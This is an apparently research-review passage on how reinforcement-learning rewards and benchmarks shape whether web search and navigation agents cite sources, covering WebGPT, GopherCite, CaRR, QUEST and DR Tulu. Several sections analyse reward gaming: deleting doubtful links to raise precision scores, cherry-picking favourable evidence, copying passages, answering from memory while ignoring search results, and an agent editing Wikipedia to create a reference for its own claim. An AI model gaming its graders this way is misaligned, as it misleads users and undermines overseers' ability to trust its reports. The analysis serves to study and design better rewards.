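A model that still cites sources after imitation training can lose the habit by chance during reinforcement learning. Suppose three attempts in a group of four succeed without a link, and the only attempt with a link fails because the agent clicked the wrong filter. The advantages are about +0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the failure, so links become less probable even though the link did not cause the failure. The opposite happens in other groups, and the effects cancel on average, but they may not cancel exactly in any one model because training is finite.

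Once links are rare, they are hard to bring back. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when half of the answers have links, but only about 0.01 when 1% do. Even a reward that favours links would then work slowly at first, because the model seldom produces an answer with a link to reinforce. Many training methods, including the original version of GRPO, also penalise the model for moving far from a reference model, usually the one it started from, which helps preserve an existing habit of citing or not citing. None of the navigation studies described here counted links before and after training, so we don't know how large these effects are.

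Strict answer matching directly rewards the model for leaving links out. Suppose an agent finds the right answer in 60% of attempts, and the check rejects any response that contains more than the answer. R(link) is then 0 and R(bare) is 0.6. With q at 0.5, the rate of change is 0.25 × −0.6, or −0.15, so training steadily removes links. Limiting or penalizing the length of the final message could have a similar effect, because web addresses are long.

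Step limits also make it harder to collect sources. WebVoyager's agent could take at most 15 steps, and WebArena's agents at most 30. If one page of search results shows three suitable desks and their prices, the agent can answer immediately. To link to each desk's own page, it may have to open three pages and return to the results twice, unless it can read the addresses from the page's code. Those five extra steps are a third of WebVoyager's limit. An agent that looks for good sources could run out of steps on a task it would otherwise have completed.

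Rewarding only task success could instead make source links more common. An agent that notes where it found each fact may work more carefully and make fewer mistakes, in which case attempts with links would succeed more often.

### Separate training for search and navigation

AI search systems already cite sources. Cai and colleagues suggest that navigation agents may not have picked up the habit in part because developers build and test the two kinds of agent separately. Search benchmarks test whether agents can find facts scattered across the web, while navigation benchmarks typically test operations within one website.

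Researchers sometimes enforce this separation. Xue and colleagues started each agent on a given website and told it not to use Google, to measure navigation alone. They had good reason, since a simple agent that ran one Google search and opened a result had solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web.

Cai and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 web tasks. A search agent solved 60 and a browser agent solved 62, but they had only 44 solved tasks in common. On those 44, the browser agent typically used nine times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) and took six times as long. The sample somewhat favours the browser agent, since the researchers left out tasks it had failed mainly because a website blocked automated visitors.

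In the capability probe described earlier, the search agent recovered 40% of the browser agent's facts and failed on 31%. The failures comprise 18% that depended on interaction with the page and 13% that reflect limits of the probe itself, such as its search tools and budget. The comparison covered only stable and reliable facts, so it excluded the rest. The share of web information that search cannot reach may therefore be smaller than one would infer from the 40% figure.

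HYWE, the combined model the researchers published in October 2026, has a search mode and a browser mode, each with its own instructions and tools. To change modes, the model includes a justification in its reasoning and then calls a switch action. The software replaces the instructions and tools and adds the earlier steps to a shared history, so the browser mode can use what the search mode found. For training, the researchers split the 3,735 demonstration trajectories wherever the mode changed, which produced 8,055 examples.

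They tested the system on 100 tasks that require page interaction and usually some searching. Each task has a checklist of facts to find and operations to perform, and the agent succeeds only if it completes every item. The table also includes two open browser agents, Microsoft's Fara-7B and ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5.

| System | Tasks completed | Facts found | Operations performed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
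| UI-TARS-1.5 | 6% | 25% | 21% |
| Fara-7B | 13% | 38% | 35% |
| Base model, search mode only | 7% | 74% | 16% |
| Base model, browser mode only | 26% | 58% | 48% |
| Base model, all tools under one prompt | 11% | 37% | 16% |
| Base model, both modes with switching | 28% | 75% | 44% |
| HYWE after training | 47% | 82% | 69% |

Giving the base model every tool under one prompt made it perform much worse than giving it the browser mode alone. Separate modes avoided this problem, but they were only slightly better than the browser mode until the model was trained on demonstrations of switching. The model switched modes in 40% of tasks before this training and in 99% afterwards. This suggests that adding a search tool to a browser agent does not necessarily mean the agent will use it well. The agent may not make good use of the web addresses the tool returns either, but the researchers did not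 measure citations, so their results don't show whether the combined model cites more often than a browser agent.

Information sources were still checked during training and final testing. Reviewers discarded demonstrations if the evidence in the trajectory did not support the result. For some tasks, they also checked that each value in the answer came from the website named in the task. In the final tests, the judge model had to identify the step and the evidence that supported each completed item.

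Before answering, the model must match each requirement of the task to a fact that confirms it, but it does this in its reasoning, which is separate from the answer the user receives. In search mode, the model is instructed to answer with a concise name, number or list. It may already have everything it needs for a citation, but neither the instructions nor the answer format requires one.

In one example, the task was to find which company supplied the data for a BBC page about financial markets. The BBC had discontinued the page, and the untrained model browsed for 70 steps before answering "Dow Jones", which none of the pages it had visited supported. The trained model searched instead, found a news report that named Morningstar, and gave that answer after eight steps. Without sources, a user could not tell which answer was based on evidence.

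Research on search agents does not necessarily reward them for giving sources either. When Cai and colleagues tested their model on search benchmarks, they told the judge to ignore any extra explanation or evidence unless it changed or contradicted the final answer.

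## Search agents rewarded only for the right answer

Search agents can cite sources more easily than navigation agents because their tools usually return each page's address as text. But researchers often train and test them on short-answer questions and give credit only for the right answer. An agent can earn this credit by guessing, by checking only part of the question, or by answering from parametric memory. In the closest controlled comparison, training with this reward slightly reduced the number of pages a model cited. Adding a reward for citations increased both the number of pages it cited and the number of questions it answered correctly.

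### Why the answers are short

Short answers are easy to grade. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions for AI assistants, each with one short answer. For example, the answer to a question about how many people enrolled in a certain acne trial is 90. The model may write out its reasoning first, but its final answer must be a number, a list or "as few words as possible". A program compares only that final answer with the reference.

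The researchers acknowledged that a useful assistant would answer a vague question by citing its sources or by keeping only the most trustworthy one. They found both approaches hard to grade and left them for future work.

BrowseComp, which OpenAI researchers published in 2025, has 1,266 questions that are hard to answer but easy to grade. Most describe their target through a series of obscure clues. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), a response must contain an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, and accuracy depends on the answer alone. Any links an agent put in its explanation would not affect its accuracy score.

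A system that writes cited reports can even do badly under these rules. In the same paper, the deep research products of Anthropic and Google both scored 0% on 60 BrowseComp questions. They often wrote long reports instead of concise answers, so we can't tell from the score whether the reports were well sourced or even contained the right answers.

Grading sources would have taken much more work. BrowseComp supplies questions and answers but no supporting pages, so Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to add them in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and told it to find the evidence. It failed on 124 questions, and the researchers dropped another 137 because they could not retrieve every page it cited, in some cases because o3 had invented the address. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the rest. Only 830 questions remained, with an average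 of 6.1 evidence documents each.

### From a grading format to a reward

A check that takes little computation is even more useful in reinforcement learning, where a grader may have to score many thousands of attempts. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to alternate between reasoning and searching, then write an answer between two markers. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. The prompt tells the model to answer "without detailed illustrations". The researchers chose not to train a second neural network to judge the responses, because it would require extra computation and because language models are sensitive to the form of the reward in large-scale training.

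*ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar method that gives partial credit, using an F1 score to measure the overlap between the answer and the reference. The method also checks the format of the response. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) lists Search-R1, ReSearch and R1-Searcher as systems that mainly reward correct final answers.

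Suppose the right answer is "St. Lawrence Parks Commission" and the model adds a link inside the answer markers. Exact matching rejects this answer, as WebArena's strictest check would. Under F1, if the link counts as one word, four of the five words match, and the score is 0.89. A one-word answer with a link added would score 0.67. The model could avoid the penalty by putting the link elsewhere in its response, but the link would not raise its score.

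Chen and colleagues left Search-R1 out of their citation results because its outputs contained no citations, while the other models cited documents in 54% to 98% of their answers. But the other models were instructed to cite, and Search-R1 was given its training prompt, which contains no such instruction, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the reward.

Researchers can grade sources automatically if they design the questions for it. *Needle in the Web* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) contains 663 questions whose answers are web pages. In each one, the user half-remembers an article, perhaps one about scientists who recovered proteins from some ancient material, and wants to find it again. The agent must name a page to succeed. A program then fetches that page, and a language model checks whether it contains all the details in the question. This is simpler than grading the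 sources for a BrowseComp answer, whose evidence may be spread over half a dozen documents.

### Right answers without evidence

When a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer or no answer earns 0, a model loses nothing by guessing. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents trained with no reward for declining to answer did so on only 0.2% to 1.7% of questions.

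They then rewarded declining, with a larger reward on questions the model was less likely to get right. In their best version, the agent declined 19% of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while its accuracy on all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. The size of the reward has to be chosen carefully, because in one experiment without prior imitation training, a fixed reward of only 0.05 for declining led the agent to decline 99.9% of questions.

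An agent can also be right without evidence by answering from memory. When Mialon and colleagues tested GPT-4 without web access, it solved some questions for which people had used the web, mostly because it had memorised the necessary facts. Even the small, 3-billion-parameter model that *Search-G1* (2026) started from answered 14% of the questions in one common test set correctly without searching. An agent might also search, ignore the results and answer from memory, and a reward for the final answer would not distinguish this from real research.

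Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, estimated how many of a small model's correct answers had support in the search results, before and after training with Search-R1's method. They tested the model on seven sets of questions and counted a result as support if it contained the right answer.

Training on outcomes raised accuracy on all seven sets, from an average of 14.0% to 37.4%. The supported share of correct answers barely changed on average, from 75.0% to 76.9%. But that share fell from 84.0% to 42.9% on Bamboogle and from 88.3% to 71.8% on MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The agent's searches also turned up the answer less often on these two sets. Training therefore sometimes made the model rely less on evidence.

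The researchers explain this with a calculation for GRPO, which compares attempts at the same question. Let n be the number of attempts, p the share that found the evidence and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Let Δ be the success rate of the attempts that found the evidence minus the success rate of the others. The total advantage of the attempts that found the evidence is then:

n × p × (1 − p) × Δ / σ

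Everything except Δ is positive, so the total is negative whenever the model does better without the evidence. Here is a made-up group of five attempts:

| Attempt | Evidence found | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | right | 1 | +0.82 |
| 2 | yes | wrong | 0 | −1.22 |
| 3 | no | right | 1 | +0.82 |
| 4 | no | right | 1 | +0.82 |
| 5 | no | wrong | 0 | −1.22 |

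One of the two attempts that found the evidence succeeded, compared with two of the three that didn't. The advantages for the two attempts with evidence add up to about −0.41 and those for the other three to +0.41, so on balance training discourages finding the evidence. The researchers note that these totals don't capture the full effect of training, which also depends on the individual words the model wrote.

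Their remedy adjusts the credit for different parts of an attempt by up to 10%. For example, it penalizes a successful search less if the model then misreads the result. This raised the supported share to 93.4% and average accuracy to 43.1%. The measure is only a rough guide to source attribution, because a passage may contain the right answer without supporting it, and the agent never has to show the passage.

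### Facts too recent to remember

Stronger models know more, so they may answer more of an old benchmark's questions from memory. In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing all tools from six recent models. They gave each model four attempts at every question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp this way, and Kimi K2.6 solved 62.0% of a Chinese version. The average over four benchmarks, including GAIA, was 38.9%. A single attempt would give lower figures, since four attempts allow for some lucky guesses.

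The researchers also removed every document that supported the right answer from a collection, then let models search what was left. All six models did worse than they had with no tools. Their average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the agents use search mainly to confirm answers they already have, and get lost when they can't.

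That may be right, but the instructions could also explain part of the drop. Without tools, the models had to make their best guess when uncertain, while under the standard search instructions they had to cross-check information from credible sources. An agent that abandons a remembered answer because it can't find support may simply be following those instructions. This could be better for a reader who wants evidence than an unsupported answer that happens to be right, although it counts as a failure in the accuracy score.

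The search records are stronger evidence that the models relied on memory. The researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model they examined, this information came from the model's own reasoning rather than from earlier search results in more than half of the queries. When a search did return supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

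Fan and colleagues built LiveBrowseComp to keep agents from answering from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on a fact from the previous 90 days. The facts come from sources such as film databases, sports results, earthquake records and lists of software vulnerabilities, and the researchers left out famous events. One question starts from a vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and leads to the year of a similar flaw in an email marketing tool.

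Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The next table gives the scores with tools, averaged over four attempts:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | −35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | −28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | −27.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | −34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | −27.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | −30.7 |
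| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | −23.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | −30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | −32.4 |
| GLM-5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | −30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | −13.8 |

DeepSeek v3.2 ranked last on BrowseComp but sixth on the new questions, ahead of GLM-5.1. A model's BrowseComp rank therefore partly reflects how much it knows. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a similar benchmark with 800 questions about recent facts, also found low scores, under 50% with web tools and under 11% without them.

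The new questions do not seem to be harder for people. Annotators who had to try for at least two hours before giving up solved 31% of them, compared with 30% of BrowseComp questions. But the models' lower scores could partly reflect the search service they all used, which may cover recent and obscure pages poorly.

LiveBrowseComp does not grade sources either. The question writers recorded the pages that led to each answer, but the judge compares only the agent's final answer with the reference. An agent could find the answer through careful research, give it without a link and receive full credit. An agent that remembers an answer and then confirms it on a page could still cite that page. Relying on memory makes missing sources more likely, but a benchmark can prevent agents from relying on memory without affecting whether they cite sources.

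### A reward that depends on cited pages

In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), Zhang, Lv and colleagues compared an outcome reward alone with a combination of outcome and citation rewards, using the same base models, training questions and tools for both. They first trained the models, which had 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 832 demonstrations by a stronger model. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,234 artificial questions that each chain together several facts.

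The agents could search, open a page and look for a keyword in it. Their answers followed a fixed format of an explanation with citations and then a short exact answer. All versions of the agent therefore cited sources from the start, and the experiment tests how each reward changed this habit.

Before training, a language model split every question into single facts, with placeholders for the people, places and things that the agent had to identify. The citation reward, which the researchers call CaRR, then takes three steps:

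1. A judge model checks whether the response names everything that a fact refers to.
2. A program collects what the agent saw of the pages it cited, up to a limit of 20 addresses. The judge checks whether this text supports the fact.
3. A program checks whether the supported facts connect to the final answer through the names they share.

The reward is the share of facts that pass all three steps. The limit in step 2 stops the agent from raising its score by citing a huge number of pages, and step 3 stops it from collecting well-sourced but irrelevant facts.

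The researchers combine the two rewards as follows:

R = (1 − a)R_o + a R_o R_r

R_o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. R_r is the citation reward divided by the highest citation reward in the group, and a is 0.3. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations are. A right answer earns 0.7 with no supported facts and up to 1 with the best support in its group. For example:

| Answer | Facts that pass, out of 10 | Outcome reward only | Combined reward |
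| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | 8 | 1 | 1.00 |
| right | 4 | 1 | 0.85 |
| right | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The combined reward can therefore still favour better-sourced answers when every attempt in a group is right.

### What happened to the citations

The researchers counted cited pages and supported facts in the larger model's answers to some BrowseComp questions, which contained 10.1 facts on average:

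| Training | Cited pages | Facts with everything named | Also supported | Also connected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Imitation, then combined reward | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The outcome reward slightly weakened the agent's habit of citing. The combined reward strengthened it, and the agent cited 23% more pages than with the outcome reward alone. Even so, only about half of the facts passed all three steps.

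These differences are small, and the researchers report neither error bars nor the number of questions. They included only questions that all the agents could solve, which excludes hard ones, where an agent might be more likely to guess. The last three columns use the same criteria as the citation reward, so their improvement after training on that reward is expected. The number of cited pages is more independent of the reward, but it doesn't show how many claims lacked a source.

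In one published example, the question starts from a charity that supports three health organisations and leads, through a city and a bus station, to the body that took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The agent trained on outcomes correctly answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission" and cited two pages, one of which supported the transfer of the road. But it had not identified the city, and its reasoning listed Ottawa and St. Paul as possibilities. The agent trained with the combined reward identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and cited eight pages covering the whole chain. A user could confirm from the first agent's answer that the commission took over the road, but could not check that this was the road in the question.

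In a second example, the task was to find the nationality of a journalist whom a spy had helped with a novel. After 37 rounds, the outcome-trained agent guessed "American" and cited a page about an American journalist with no connection to the spy. The link worked and the page supported the sentence beside it, but the page was not evidence for the answer. The other agent found the right journalist, an Australian, after 54 rounds.

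These results may not apply to navigation agents, because Zhang, Lv and colleagues did not test a visual browser. The citation reward might have a smaller effect on an agent that has to copy web addresses from screenshots, or a larger one on an agent that did not cite sources before training.

### Accuracy and ablations

The citation reward also improved accuracy. The researchers tested every version with two limits on how much text the model could process per question: 64,000 tokens, as in training, and 128,000. Averaging their results over BrowseComp, its Chinese version, GAIA and another search benchmark called xbench-DeepSearch gives:

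| Training | 4B, 64,000 | 4B, 128,000 | 30B, 64,000 | 30B, 128,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 22.8% | 30.3% | 29.3% | 37.6% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 27.8% | 28.7% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| Imitation, then combined reward | 32.8% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 43.0% |

The outcome reward helped considerably with the shorter limit, but with the longer one it left both models slightly worse than imitation alone. The researchers think the outcome reward taught the models to take shortcuts, which save text when the limit is short but fail on questions that need more checking. Consistent with this, the number of tool calls kept falling late in training with the outcome reward but rose with the combined reward.

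To see which parts of the method mattered, the researchers changed them one at a time and retrained the smaller model. These are the results with the longer limit:

| Version | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method, a = 0.3 | 17.5% | 24.7% | 54.0% | 50.2% |
| Outcome reward only, a = 0 | 14.7% | 17.5% | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| a = 0.1 | 13.0% | 18.0% | 46.0% | 46.3% |
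| a = 0.5 | 17.0% | 20.8% | 49.3% | 42.4% |
| Without the naming check | 16.5% | 23.2% | 50.7% | 46.6% |
| Without the connection check | 15.1% | 20.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% |
| Citation reward for wrong answers too | 13.3% | 14.0% | 40.3% | 40.8% |

A moderate weight worked best. The researchers suggest that a larger one distracts the model from finding the right answer. Removing the connection check was more harmful than removing the naming check, because without it the agent learned to collect facts that satisfied a clue but were unrelated to its answer.

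Accuracy fell most when wrong answers also received the citation reward. On all four benchmarks, it was lower than with the outcome reward alone and lower than before reinforcement learning began. Early in training, many groups contain few or no right answers. A well-cited wrong answer can then have the highest reward in its group, so training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers.

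## How training can reward citations

OpenAI's WebGPT learned to browse and cite at the same time in 2021, because the people who rated its answers needed references to judge their accuracy. In more recent projects, language models check each cited page and the result becomes part of the reward. These rewards favour answers with sources, but an agent can satisfy some of them with very few links. The agents trained this way differ in other respects from the agents they are compared with, so their scores don't show how much the reward contributed.

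### Raters who needed references

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At each step the model received a written summary of its progress and the current page, then issued one command. It could search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back or quote a passage.

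To quote, the model wrote out a passage from the page. If the software found that passage there, it saved the text with the page's title and domain name. When browsing ended, the model received the question and its saved quotations and wrote an answer with numbered references. The model could write an answer only if it had saved at least one quotation, but it could still leave sentences without a reference. For one published answer, about why some words count as "bad", the model saved five quotations and cited two.

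The model first learned from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using a graphical version of the same browser. The researchers then collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which people saw two answers with their references and chose the better one. The instructions asked for answers that were relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy references. About 16,000 of these comparisons went into training a reward model, a network that gives an answer and its references a single score. If one answer scores d points higher than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is:

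1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance.

In the best version, a model trained by imitation wrote 64 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. People preferred these answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. The figure was 69% against the highest-voted Reddit answers, even after the researchers removed the references to make the comparison fair. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less. People preferred the resulting answers to those of the imitation-only model 58% of the time, compared with 68% for picking the best of 64.

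The references were meant mainly to help raters check claims. Checking an arbitrary claim can take expertise and a long search. Raters can check whether a quotation supports the claim more quickly, and they agree more often when they do. Graders of navigation agents needed references less because they could inspect the agent's trajectory or compare its answer with a known one.

WebGPT shows that a model can browse the web and still cite sources. We can't tell which part of its training mattered most, because the demonstrations, the quote command and the ratings all encouraged citation, and the researchers trained no version without them. WebGPT also worked entirely in text, so it never had to copy an address from a screenshot.

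Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure encourages a model to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it replied that you can "make a wish come true by the power of thought". They also worried that citations made the answers look more authoritative and that users would rely too much on those answers. As one remedy, they proposed training models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

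Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, took a similar approach with DeepMind's GopherCite model. Software sent the user's question to Google and gave the model text from the results, so GopherCite did not browse the web itself. The model then wrote a claim, the title of a document and a quotation, and the software blocked any quotation that did not match the document exactly. The model learned this format easily, and after only 60 steps of imitation training it quoted word for word about 75% of the time even without the block.

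Raters judged whether each of GopherCite's answers was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that all of the answer was true. The answers met both standards for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set from ELI5. When GopherCite declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

A supported answer could still be false, because the source might be wrong or misleading. GopherCite also wrote the claim before the quotation, and its developers did not try to ensure that the claim was based on the quotation. The model could have answered from memory and then found a supporting passage.

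### A program that checks each link

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the human raters with language models and scripts. QUEST is a family of open deep research agents with 2 to 35 billion parameters. The agents search and read pages through text tools, so they receive web addresses as text.

The researchers made demonstrations with sources by adding links to existing ones, which takes little work. They had Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, attempt their artificial tasks and kept the attempts that scored well enough. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then added a link beside each factual claim in the finished answers, using the agent's reasoning and a log of the pages it had visited. The link may point to a page that agrees with the claim rather than the one the agent took it from, but the user can check the claim either way. People inspected 100 of the resulting reports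 and rejected two, one for leaving out required content and one for repeating itself.

In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer gets two scores between 0 and 1. The first, s_rubric, measures how well the answer meets the task's requirements. For tasks with checkable answers, a script calculates it from a tree of small checks, a design taken from *Mind2Web 2*. For open-ended reports, a language model compares the agent's report with a reference report.

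The other score, s_fact, measures the links:

1. The grader extracts every pair of a claim and a link from the answer and removes duplicates.
2. It retrieves each linked page.
3. GPT-5-mini labels each pair as supported, unsupported or unknown.
4. s_fact is the number of supported pairs divided by the number of supported and unsupported pairs. An answer with no inline links gets 0.

The total reward is:

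R = 0.75 s_rubric + 0.25 s_fact s_rubric

An answer that fails the task completely gets no reward, however good its links are. A perfect answer gets 0.75 without links and up to 1 with them. CaRR, the citation reward in *Chaining the Evidence*, also gives no credit for citations when the answer is wrong.

QUEST uses a version of GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task. Consider again the four attempts to find the price of a desk, and suppose that s_rubric measures only the price and that the links on correct answers support them:

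| Attempt | Price | Link | QUEST's reward | Advantage | Advantage with outcome reward only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | right | yes | 1 | +1.26 | +1 |
| 2 | right | no | 0.75 | +0.70 | +1 |
| 3 | wrong | yes | 0 | −0.98 | −1 |
| 4 | wrong | no | 0 | −0.98 | −1 |

Training still reinforces the right answer without a link, but only a little more than half as strongly as the one with a link. This seems sensible while the agent is learning to find prices, since a right answer without a source is more useful than a wrong answer with one.

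Once the agent can do the task, training begins to discourage answers without links. If all four attempts find the right price and two include links, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.75, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The size of the bonus hardly matters in such a group, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A bonus of 0.05 would give the same advantages as one of 0.25.

This kind of reward can only strengthen links that the agent already produces, and it works slowly when those links are rare. The edited demonstrations address this by teaching the agent to link before reinforcement learning begins.

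For reports, the formula penalizes leaving out every source fairly lightly. The comparison with the reference report gives s_rubric a value of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A report at the top level with no links earns 0.75. A report one level lower whose links all check out earns the same score, 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75, so perfect sourcing makes up for one level of quality in this case.

### Citing only what is safe

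Because s_fact is a form of citation precision, an agent can raise it by removing links, as described earlier. Suppose an answer contains ten claims and meets every requirement of the task, so that s_rubric is 1. If the agent links all ten claims and eight of the links support them, s_fact is 0.8 and the reward is 0.95. If it keeps only the link it is surest of, s_fact and the reward both rise to 1, so the agent gains 0.05 by deleting nine links, seven of which supported their claims.

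The task's own requirements can prevent this. Xie and colleagues told the model that wrote their checkable tasks to include source checks in the more complex trees and to make them critical, so that a missing link fails that part of the task. Four graduate students inspected 50 of the resulting scripts and found faulty checks in six. One recurring fault was that a script did not explicitly fail an answer with no links. None of the four main criteria for reports (instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight) is about sources, so a report's reward depends more heavily on s_fact and is more affected by its weakness.

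Another gap is that the calculation leaves out links labeled "unknown". This is fair when a website blocks automated visitors, but it means the agent isn't penalized for linking to an unreadable page. If the judge also labels invented addresses "unknown" because no page loads, the agent isn't penalized for those either.

Deep research products invent web addresses often enough to matter. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten commercial systems. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of links did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The system that gave the most links, 113 per question, also had the highest share of such links. Rewarding agents for the number of links they give could therefore make the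 problem worse.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, designed a reward that also counts uncited claims. DR Tulu is an open research agent with 8 billion parameters that writes long reports. Its tools return numbered passages, and it cites a passage by wrapping the claim in a tag with the passage's identifier. A language model extracts the claims from the report, and each claim c gets two scores:

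- Recall, r(c), is 1 if the cited passages fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. If the claim has no citation, a judge decides whether it needs one. r(c) is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't.
- Precision, p(c), is 1 if the cited passages are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. It is 1 if the claim has no citation.

The two are combined as F1(c) = 2 r(c) p(c) / (r(c) + p(c)), which is 0 if both are 0. With A as the average of F1(c) over all claims, and V as the share of cited identifiers that match a passage the tools really returned, the citation reward is:

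0.6 A + 0.4 V

V is 0 if the report cites nothing.

Here is how the two rewards score an answer with ten claims that all need a source, assuming each citation is attached to a different claim and points to a real page or passage:

| Citations in the answer | QUEST's s_fact | DR Tulu's citation reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten, all supporting | 1 | 1 |
| Six, five of them supporting | 0.83 | 0.70 |
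| Five, all supporting | 1 | 0.70 |
| One, supporting | 1 | 0.46 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Under DR Tulu's reward, an agent can no longer get full marks with one safe citation. But one such citation still earns 0.46, mostly because V rises from 0 to 1, and the other nine claims together add only 0.54.

The two middle rows show a different weakness in DR Tulu's reward, which stays the same when the bad citation is removed. A claim that needs a source scores 0 whether its citation is irrelevant or missing, but 0.67 if the citation partly supports it. An agent that is unsure whether a passage supports a claim therefore earns more reward on average by citing the passage. This could leave users with more citations that don't support their claims, which are harder to notice than missing ones. QUEST's reward instead favors leaving out a doubtful link, because including it can lower s_fact.

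### Copying passages and choosing evidence

An agent can also make its claims easier to support by copying sentences straight from its sources. Every citation will then match, but the report may be of little use. Shao and colleagues list this among the tricks that their training method can catch. Their main reward comes from a list of criteria for each question, which a language model updates during training. The model compares eight reports by the agent, looks for strengths and faults that the existing criteria miss, and can add a criterion that penalises copying. The software then drops any new criterion on which all eight reports score the same, and keeps up to five that best separate the reports.

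Nakano and colleagues considered the more worrying possibility that an agent able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own claim. Reinforcement learning would probably encourage this if the agent ever stumbled on it, even if no demonstrator had done it. They judged the risk very low for WebGPT because it could only send searches and follow existing links. A navigation agent clicks and types on live websites, so anyone who trains one with a citation reward would have to block such edits or exclude pages the agent can change.

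The judge's mistakes matter too, because in borderline cases an agent might learn to make claims that the judge accepts but the page doesn't support. Xie and colleagues had two language models label the same 500 pairs of claims and links, and the labels agreed in 91.8% of cases. Most disagreements involved pages that would not load or claims that the page only partly supported. The agreement rate is reassuring about clear cases, but neither model was GPT-5-mini, which normally checks links during training, and two models can agree on a wrong label.

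Even a perfect judge that checks one link at a time would not stop an agent from citing only the evidence that supports its claim. Suppose four reviewers call a desk flimsy and one calls it sturdy. An agent that reports "reviewers find it sturdy" and links to the favourable review may pass the check, although a reader who saw all five reviews would disagree. CaRR requires the facts to connect to the final answer, which excludes irrelevant sources but would not make the agent cite the four unfavourable reviews.

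### Turning the reward off and on

DR Tulu's citations improved substantially over its training. The following scores are percentages on 100 questions about scientific literature:

| Version | Citation precision | Citation recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, Qwen3-8B, with search tools | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| After imitation | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| OpenAI's deep research, for comparison | 77.4 | 43.1 |

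The base model already cited sources when instructed to. Training it to imitate demonstrations, many of them written by GPT-5, raised citation precision and recall by about 11 points each. Reinforcement learning added another 25 points to precision and 20 to recall. These scores don't show whether recall rose because the agent left fewer claims uncited or because its citations supported its claims better.

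The researchers used the citation reward for only about a third of the reinforcement learning. They switched it off after step 650 of 4,000 because it no longer seemed to improve performance and the many calls to the judge greatly slowed training. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because the agent's citations were getting worse.

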